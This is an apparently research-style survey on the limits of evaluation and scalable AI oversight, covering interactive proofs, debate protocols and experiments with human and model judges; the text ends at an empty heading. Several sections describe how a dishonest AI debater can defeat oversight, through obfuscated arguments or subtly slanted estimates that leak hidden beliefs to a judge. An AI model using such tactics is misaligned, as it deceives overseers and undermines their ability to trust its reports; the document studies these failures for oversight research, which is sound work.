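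Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem for deduction. On one standard account, a statement's information is the set of possible worlds it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only worlds that the premises already rule out, so deduction never adds information. Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction" in 1973. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes him asking, "what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

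D'Agostino and Floridi describe several earlier answers. Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be psychologically new to someone but asserts nothing beyond its axioms. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would make every logical consequence visible on inspection. For statements built from "and", "or" and "not", a truth table is such a notation, since it lists every combination of true and false. But a table for 30 basic statements has more than a billion rows, and most computer scientists believe that no method of checking logical consequence is fast in every case. So premises can contain information that takes more work to extract than anyone can do.

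Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, explains that a proposition may seem to leave open some possibilities that only reasoning can eliminate. For someone who hasn't tried dividing it by 23, "2,047 is prime" is a possibility of this kind, although Hintikka developed his theory for formal logic rather than arithmetic. He distinguished surface information, which takes these merely apparent possibilities into account, from depth information, which does not. Deduction can therefore increase surface information while depth information stays the same. Hintikka proposed measuring surface information by how difficult it is to eliminate the merely apparent possibilities.

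D'Agostino and Floridi object that Hintikka's theory covers only a restricted set of deductions. It treats reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative because a mechanical procedure can always settle it, even if that procedure would take far too long. They instead measure how much a proof relies on temporary assumptions. Suppose a program takes either path A or path B, and each path deletes customer data. To conclude that the program deletes data, a reviewer assumes path A and sees what follows, then does the same for path B. The premises contain neither assumption, so D'Agostino and Floridi call both virtual information. Without such assumptions, their logic has a procedure whose running time grows with the square of the problem's size. Allowing assumptions within assumptions lets the logic prove more but takes more computation.

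Theories of knowledge face the same difficulty, called logical omniscience. If a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with her evidence, she knows every logical consequence of what she knows, including the factors of every number. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to avoid this. One allows impossible worlds, such as one where 2,047 is prime. Another, algorithmic knowledge, counts a person as knowing only what she has a procedure for working out, which is close to how Xu and colleagues define a reader. They found that the approaches can express the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially where probabilities are involved. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, later proposed a solution in which a sentence's content includes both its topic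 and the conditions under which it is true.

H(Y|X) involves the same idealization. It is zero for 2,047 because it measures the uncertainty of a reader who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the number. The assumption suits Shannon's original subject, the limits of communication, but even there researchers have begun to model reasoning separately. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a model in which the receiver can make deductions, so the sender need not transmit every fact individually.

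### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, approached the value of computation by trying to define what increases when matter organizes itself, as it did when life evolved. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he recommends "logical depth", roughly the number of computational steps in an object's most plausible history.

His definition imagines monkeys typing random programs into a computer. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer outputs x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. The object x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

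P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

With b = 10, this means that programs finishing within t steps account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability of getting x. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no way of producing them is much shorter than copying them out. The second million digits of π look as random as the coin tosses, but a short, slow program can calculate them. They may therefore be deep, though Bennett notes that nobody has proved it.

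A deep object contains evidence of a long computation, and someone who receives it doesn't have to repeat the work. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", no fast process can make a deep object from a shallow one. But depth depends on the quickest plausible way to make an object, so it doesn't measure how useful a hint is, which depends on what the reader already has. For example, two large random primes together with their product are shallow, or nearly so, because a program can start with the primes and multiply them. Someone who has only the product has to factor it, and giving her one of the primes could save centuries of computation.

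In his slides for a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett also used the phrase "irony of inscrutability" for the reader's problem of having information but being unable to use it because of limited computing ability.

### What an assistant can and cannot supply

The uncertainty a reader is left with can be split into two parts:

H_𝒱(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + [H_𝒱(Y|X) − H(Y|X)]

H(Y|X) is the information gap. It is the same for every reader, and nobody can reduce it by processing X. The part in brackets is the computation gap, which depends on the reader's methods and can fall to zero with enough help. The reader who could use only three facts about a number had an information gap of zero and a computation gap of 0.518 bits.

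An evaluator with a computation gap can benefit even from an assistant she doesn't trust, because she can check the suggestions herself, whatever the assistant's motives. Suppose she wants to know whether 2,047 is prime. If the assistant suggests 23 as a divisor, the division comes out exactly and she knows that 2,047 is not prime. If it suggests 29, the remainder is 17 and she has wasted one division. If it refuses to answer, she is no worse off.

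This protection covers only what she can check. If she believes the assistant's claim that 2,047 is prime, she will be wrong. Pimentel and Cotterell describe a reasoner who believes that two unrelated quantities tend to match. When two options are equally likely, this reasoner gives a 2/3 chance to the one that matches the signal, which raises the average penalty from 1 bit to 1.085. Xu and colleagues exclude such losses by assuming that the reader uses the best method available, even if that means ignoring the signal, but real evaluators may not do so. The next section describes ways to turn an assistant's claims into steps an evaluator can check.

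Computation does not help when the necessary information is missing. Suppose a program sends marketing emails and the question is whether the customers on its list agreed to receive them. The consent records are in a database that nobody in the chain opens, and the same program runs equally often on lists with consent and lists without. The text of the program is then independent of the answer. Xu and colleagues prove that such a text contains no usable information about the answer, whatever methods the reader has. Anything an assistant computes from the text alone is also independent of the answer, so a longer analysis or a second opinion on the same text would not help. An assistant that had seen the database could help by supplying evidence, but the evaluator would need some reason to believe its report.

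In the timeout example, a programmer without the library's manual has an information gap of 1 bit. A 2,000-page manual can replace that with a computational gap, because she then has all the evidence but may not find the relevant line. An assistant can then point her to the page.

This suggests a test for when we don't know whether an evaluator lacks information or computation. If hints computed only from material she already has make her verdicts more accurate, at least part of what she lacked was computation. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the material may not contain the answer or the assistant may also be unable to work it out.

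## How can an evaluator check an answer it could not have found?

A reader can check that 23 divides 2,047 with one division. Most long computations leave no evidence that is so quick to check. If an assistant spends a billion steps on a question and reports "no fault", the evaluator could repeat them, but then the assistant has saved her no work. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have looked for ways to test a claim with far less work than it took to produce.

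One main tool is the interactive proof. A prover with a lot of computing power claims that a statement is true. A verifier with little power questions the prover, usually choosing some questions at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The method is complete if an honest prover can almost always persuade the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small chance of persuading the verifier of a false one.

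Suppose a helper multiplies two matrices A and B, each a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and hands over the result C. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can test C without calculating the product by choosing a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is right, the two results always agree. If even one entry of C is wrong, they disagree at least half the time, so ten random lists leave at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the error.

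In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in the class PSPACE. These are the yes/no questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes.

### Cross-examination, step by step

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed for AI oversight in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who has won. Irving and his colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

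Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of the debate the judge has to read. They represent a question as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one bit by a fixed rule such as AND or OR. One debater, Alice, argues that the circuit's output is 0. The other, Bob, argues that it is 1. Their method is called cross-examination:

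1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can simply point to that.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs, and compares them with the gate's rule. She decides for Bob if the step is wrong or if the final gate shows 1, and otherwise for Alice.

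Suppose a circuit has inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 and three gates. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two inputs, gate 2 is the AND of the last two, and gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, so Alice has to lie to defend an output of 0. If she writes 0, 1, 0, Bob names gate 3, because 0 OR 1 is 1. If she writes 0, 0, 0 so that gate 3 checks out, he names gate 2, because 1 AND 1 is 1. Every list ending in 0 has a wrong step, because the only list without one is the true list, which ends in 1. When the true output is 0, Alice writes the true values and every gate Bob could name checks out.

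The judge needs log₂(size) bits to identify the gate, where size is the number of gates, and three more bits for the values. For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, just over a billion, that is 33 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

Alice and Bob still have to do the rest of the work. Alice writes a billion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The judge trusts neither of them, but she depends on Bob to look for errors, because the lack of a challenge proves nothing if he couldn't or wouldn't look.

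Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second method, in which the judge reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth, the length of its longest path from input to output. The debaters walk down from the final gate. At an AND gate that Alice claims is 0, she must point to an input that is 0. At an OR gate that Bob claims is 1, he must point to an input that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. This method suits wide, shallow circuits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge could have to read about 1,000 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

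### How little can a judge read?

Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge of a debate must read a long transcript and reason about it. Alice can write out every step of that reasoning and Bob can point to one step he says is wrong, so a new judge has only that step to check. If a circuit of m gates could do the old judge's reasoning, the new judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits.

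Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a debate can settle while the judge reads O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here n is the length of the question in bits, and O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. The suffix /poly means that the computer also gets an advice string, a note of limited length that is the same for every question of n bits.

The argument in the other direction counts the positions a judge could read. If she reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those she has already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions she could ever read. If ℓ is proportional to log n, that number is at most a fixed power of n. The debaters can then skip the rounds she would never read, and an advice string can hold a table of her whole procedure.

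The same counting gives a lower bound. Some questions depend on every bit of their input, such as whether a string contains an even number of ones. For these, the judge must be able to reach every input bit, because changing one she cannot reach could change the right answer but not her verdict. She therefore needs at least log₂ n bits. A judge who uses randomness and may err up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

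For an input of n = 1 million bits, the lower bound is 20 bits. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. It is 43 bits if the old judge's reasoning takes n² gates, and higher for larger powers of n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate their theorem when they conclude that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is.

The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning move, and a judge who follows a fixed procedure and never misreads anything. The question has an exact definition that everyone knows, and the judge can look up any bit of it. She also knows how the circuit fits together, so she can tell which two gates feed gate 700,000,000.

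Because the judge has access to the question, cross-examination makes up for computation the judge cannot do, but it does not supply information the judge lacks. In the marketing email example, debating the program's text cannot establish whether the customers gave consent, because no step of the debate leads to a consent record.

### Asking a person about one step

A question like "Is this clause unfair to the tenant?" cannot be written as a circuit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents such judgments by an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. The computation becomes a set of instructions, some of which consult the oracle. The oracle mainly stands for human judgment, but it can also represent a search result or a sensor reading, so evidence from outside the question can enter through it too.

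Classical interactive proofs fail in this setting because Shamir's theorem is false if the computation may consult an arbitrary black box. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve each one. A single prover claims that she would approve them all. One bad clause changes the answer, and the other clauses don't reveal which one it is, so a verifier without further help has to ask the lawyer about nearly all of them. If there is also a second debater who wants to win, the lawyer only has to read the clause he names.

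The debate is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is. The 2018 theorem could require the honest side to do exponentially more work than the judge.

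During training, the debaters use what they have learned to predict what a person would say, and only the judge's questions go to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage no human judgments after training. Users would accept the first model's answer unless the second model objected, so they would depend entirely on the second model to object to wrong answers.

Real people also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at each step. The debaters then draw the answer at random with that probability, each contributing part of the random number so that neither controls it. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by asking the oracle repeatedly. The theorem requires the computation to be stable, meaning that a small shift in the probabilities of the human answers causes a shift in the probability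 of the final answer that is at most K times as large, for some constant K.

The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants, which for K = 1 come to about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and a practical version might need far fewer.

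The debaters also have a lot of work to do. Alice has to write out the entire argument in enough detail that a person with unlimited patience could check every step. For software, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to documenting why every piece of the code works, so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

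### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole argument. Alice supports her claim with a few subclaims, Bob challenges one, and Alice breaks down only that one. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, the full version has a million basic claims, but the debate follows only one branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two models debating a change to a large program. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, the coder traces the function, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, a claim that a person can check quickly.

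This works if Bob can tell which subclaim is false. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can prevent that by splitting an easy question into hard ones, and that these "obfuscated arguments" arose naturally in experiments.

Take a 600-digit number N that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Fast tests show that N is not prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters know that "N is prime" is false. Alice claims it anyway. She divides the possible factors, which run up to the square root of N, into 1,000 equal ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to know which. If he guesses, he has about a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and Alice then splits the range he picked into another 1,000. After about 100 rounds, only one possible factor is left. The judge divides N by it, finds a remainder,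 and awards the debate to Alice.

Every step the judge sees is correct. The 2018 theorem isn't affected because it assumes unlimited computing power, which would solve Bob's problem but which realistic debaters don't have.

### Putting a probability on every subclaim

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

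Bob responds to the argument about N by giving each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. He can give all these estimates and still be certain that one range contains a factor. Alice now has to name a range where 99.9% is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

The drawback is that some true arguments fail too. If N really were prime, all 1,000 of Alice's claims would be true and Bob's estimates would each be off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she would gain almost nothing by correcting one. To win, she needs a different argument whose conclusion does not depend on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement stability. They defend it because, they argue, people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments.

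The prover-estimator protocol has two proven guarantees. An honest prover wins against any estimator if she has a stable argument made of subclaims she can solve. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator wins on average, whether or not the prover's argument is stable, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. An unstable true claim may therefore lose, but the protocol is designed so that an unstable false claim does not win.

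The second result has two weaknesses. It holds on average over a population of questions, so a dishonest prover might still win with a false answer on a few. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only if she commits to a strategy first. An earlier preprint contained an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected. The preprint had defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given the others, but the proof needed each subclaim's probability on its own.

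### Sampling the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and she marks 66 papers as meeting both conditions. If the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of her marks are false. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of choosing a false one.

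If Alice marks only 50 of the 99, one false mark can overturn her majority, and Bob's chance falls to 1 in 50. So the protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is ρ. Bob checks that ρ is below an agreed limit, then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false subclaims form one of those sets, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. For 66 marks out of 99, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and for 50 marks it is 50. The argument about N has a ρ of 1,000, so Bob can reject it without looking for a factor.

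The debate repeats this at each level until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly. With d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is about 1 in 882 for five levels that each split like the 66 papers. An honest Alice with the right kind of argument never loses, so the debaters can repeat the debate until a lie would almost certainly have been caught. About 4,060 repetitions, each ending in one human judgment, catch a false answer 99% of the time. The full tree has 99⁵ basic claims, about 9.5 billion.

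The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that the number of human judgments can't be reduced much further as long as human judgment is a black box. In the same five-level example, any checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 865 human judgments, even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see the whole tree.

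The class of problems an evaluator can check this way is still limited, because someone has to find an argument with low sensitivity at every level, and everyone has to accept the rule that combines the subclaims. Counting papers is a questionable rule, since sixty papers that reuse one survey may all be sound but amount to little more than one piece of evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this problem of aggregating correlated evidence as a reason that debate and recursive reward modeling may not work.

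If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same when a few human answers change, and for oracles with a special algebraic structure. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a later single-prover method on images of handwritten digits, using circuits that took a majority vote over random partial views. These experiments are weak evidence about harder problems, because the judge could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as he queried.

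All these theorems describe what the best strategies achieve, but training has to find those strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* notes that debate still lacks guarantees that training will explore enough strategies. The debaters also need to know how the judge would rule, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that debaters who each minimize their worst-case loss have no helpful guarantee of learning this.

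### When the person makes the mistake

In debate protocols that consult an oracle, the human's answers define what is correct. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the procedure as M(H), where H is the human and M is the algorithm that consults her. If her answers vary at random, M can compensate by asking more often. If she is wrong in the same direction every time, asking again does not help, and M must reach a good conclusion despite her mistakes.

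Irving separates the question of whether M(H) would be safe if carried out in full from the question of whether debate reaches the same result with less work. The theorems address the second question. So if lawyers consistently overlook a certain trap in indemnity clauses, even a perfect debate will approve contracts that contain it.

People can also know what to check and do it badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study one language model as the prover and a person as the verifier. Suppose that a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. If every bungled check passes, which is the worst case, a false claim passes with probability at most

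1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it only once a false claim would have had less than a chosen chance of passing every check so far. That limit holds whatever the model says. A true claim can still fail a check if the model answers inadequately or the person makes a mistake, so more checks give it more chances to be rejected.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix product with the same total effort. In their example, a person who does the whole multiplication gets it right with probability 93.8%, so a false product could pass 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of the random-list test described above lower that to 3.3%, though each round alone misses half of all errors. The minimum chance of accepting a true product also falls, from 93.8% to 91.1%. If the limits are 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection, only the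 five-round test meets both.

These figures come from assumptions about how difficult each task is, not from tests with people. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, its false-acceptance bound fell to 3.4% and it qualified too. The comparison shows that splitting a check can help, but not how often.

Small checks work here because a single wrong entry affects half of all the random tests. Many errors affect far fewer. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A randomly chosen check finds the conflict 1% of the time, so even a person who never makes mistakes would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Checking each requirement once would be quicker. If she makes a mistake in 5% of checks, she needs 314, and a conflict-free schedule is guaranteed only about a one in ten million chance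 of passing them all. A competing debater who has read the schedule could point her straight to the conflict, but she would then be relying on him to have looked.

### A correct verdict from a slanted debate

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win with the right verdict and still use the debate to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

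They model this with the protocol for variable human answers. At each step, Alice estimates a probability and shifts it slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact Q that the judge has not been asked to assess, such as the neglected maintenance. Because honest estimates also contain some error, the cross-examiner objects only when an estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. A small enough shift therefore hardly changes Alice's chance of winning. Holland and colleagues measure the leak by the mutual information between Q and what the judge sees, given the question. They prove that it grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until it approaches the total information in Q.

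With K = 1, the theorem protects Alice's chance of winning for shifts of up to 1/2,400. At that size, it guarantees a large leak only for debates of about six million steps. Much shorter debates could also leak a lot, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but the proof does not establish that they do.

As a partial remedy, Bob may also object when Alice's estimates lean the same way over a window of W consecutive steps. Random errors tend to cancel over a long window but a deliberate slant doesn't, so the smallest detectable slant shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. An unslanted debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose slant exceeds the threshold wins less than 1% of the time. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any of the shifts that the earlier theorem showed were safe for Alice, and the judge has to check the estimates across the whole window.

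## Do experiments show assisted judges gaining computation or gaining information?

The proofs about debate assume ideal debaters and an ideal judge. Experiments put people and language models in those roles and follow two designs.

In one design, the assistants can read a passage that the judge cannot see, so the judge has an information gap. In the other, the judge sees the whole problem, such as a programming exercise and a proposed solution, but may be unable to tell whether the solution works. If the problem determines the answer, that judge has only a computation gap.

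Experimenters usually compare debate with the judge answering alone and with consultancy, in which a single assistant argues for one answer and the judge can question the assistant. In most studies the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat.

### Passages the judge cannot see

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction stories and hard comprehension questions from the QuALITY test set, each with two possible answers. The judges had not read the story. The debaters, many from New York University's debate team, had read it, and each defended one answer. They could quote short extracts, and the website highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

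The judges started with almost no idea of the answer, with opening estimates between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. Both people and language models served as judges.

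| Judges and experts | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (from earlier work) |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

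Khan and colleagues also varied what the model judges could read. Judges did best with only quotations, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with only arguments. Adding free-form arguments to the quotations made judges less accurate because the arguments helped whichever side was wrong. So most of the benefit came from reading parts of the story.

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge saw on average 3.5% of the story. The debaters gave the judge information by showing that text, but finding it also took computation. An experiment that hides the passage from the judge therefore measures both kinds of help at once.

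### Why these gains leave the inequality intact

If a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right, a verdict on an even-odds question carries 0.03 bits about the answer when it is 60% accurate and 0.47 bits when it is 88% accurate. The assisted verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges therefore carried about sixteen times as much information as their unaided ones.

This gain doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the debaters had read the story and the transcript contained parts of it. The story is side information, so it counts toward the ceiling. Careful readers nearly always agree on the answers to these questions, which puts the ceiling close to 1 bit.

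In these experiments, judges assisted by debate never outperformed judges who had the story. The inequality doesn't guarantee this result, because a tired reader may extract less information from a story than it contains.

The results count against premise 1 of the objection, that the chain learns about the target only from the human's judgments. This applies only in settings where assistants have evidence the judge lacks and can prove that it is real. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story to support it. Their model judges sometimes believed quotations even when the verification program had marked them as unverified.

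### Problems the judge can see but not solve

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both designs in one study. They took 128 questions from each of nine test sets. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of equal or lower ability played the judge.

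When an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat the judge answering alone but not a judge who had the article. In the other six sets, debate gave judges who were weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant sometimes argues for a wrong answer. They also suspect that training had prepared their judges to answer questions directly, and that judging a debate was unfamiliar to them.

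In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend. Judges were as easily convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In a debate where one debater chose its answer, judges were much better at catching wrong choices but slightly less accurate when the choice was right.

More capable models have since produced a clearer result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and both arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the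 proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic, so no model has to argue for a position it would not have chosen.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even when most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy → debate |
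|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

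The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. It gives the share in which the judge worked through the problem instead of summarizing what the participants had said.

The gap in solving ability does not explain which pairs gained, since the last pair has a wider gap than the first and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and neither held for the two that didn't, so these five pairs cannot show which condition matters more. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge is prompted. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points.

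These judges already had all the evidence, so they gained computation. The critic found an input that made the program fail, or a grid that the proposed rule got wrong, and the judge could test it. This is close to what the theory of checking describes, but the results fall short of it in two ways.

Judges who read the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own score on every pair that gained. Copying the critic would produce the same result. The judges seem to have checked the critic's claims, based on the transcripts, but the critics were trying to be accurate. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a critic tries to mislead, which is the case where the proofs guarantee protection.

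Cross-examination also made little difference. The judge's verdict after reading only the opening statements matched its verdict after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes less computation than a debate but lacks its guarantees.

Zhang and colleagues, whose theory of human checking was discussed in the previous section, tested a single prover against a model verifier on hard science and exam questions. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the verifier accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest. In two stress tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't measure how reliably a person would check.

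### When people lack time or knowledge

Anthropic's 2022 experiment used a chat assistant instead of debate. The assistant often made mistakes, and people could question it however they liked. The two tasks, each with four possible answers, happen to separate the computation gap from the information gap fairly well.

In one task, participants had five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The story was on the screen, so they had the evidence but too little time to read it all. They were right 49% of the time alone and 77% with the assistant, which scored at most 67% on its own. Participants asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the story for them.

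The other task used MMLU, a set of exam questions on many specialist subjects. People often lacked the facts and could not look them up. They scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score on its own was 66%. With no text to check against, they asked the same question in several ways, restarted the conversation and looked for inconsistencies. This was a weaker safeguard than checking the text. When participants' pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on the exams, compared with 88% on the stories.

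Only five people worked on each task, and Anthropic left out one from each group who did far better than the others without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could find out when to trust the assistant. An overseer of a more capable system would not have this feedback.

In the newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

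The debaters' advantage was information, even though they had no hidden passage and the study resembles the design in which everyone sees the same material. The questions depended on facts. One asked whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Nobody can deduce the answer from the question, so if the debaters knew it, they knew it from pretraining. Nothing in the protocol verified what they told the judge.

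The 16-point rise makes the result look stronger than it is. The number of people rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and percentages from a group that size are uncertain by about ten points either way, so the final 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. It is also only nine points above the final figure for consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce between groups this small. Carro and colleagues tested the change within each group, and it was significant for debate.

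Pooling judges helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups voted after reading the debates and each vote was weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing.

Results for model judges were mixed. Before debate, the five proprietary models were right 85% to 93% of the time, so the debaters had little knowledge to add. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

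### The same evidence, divided up

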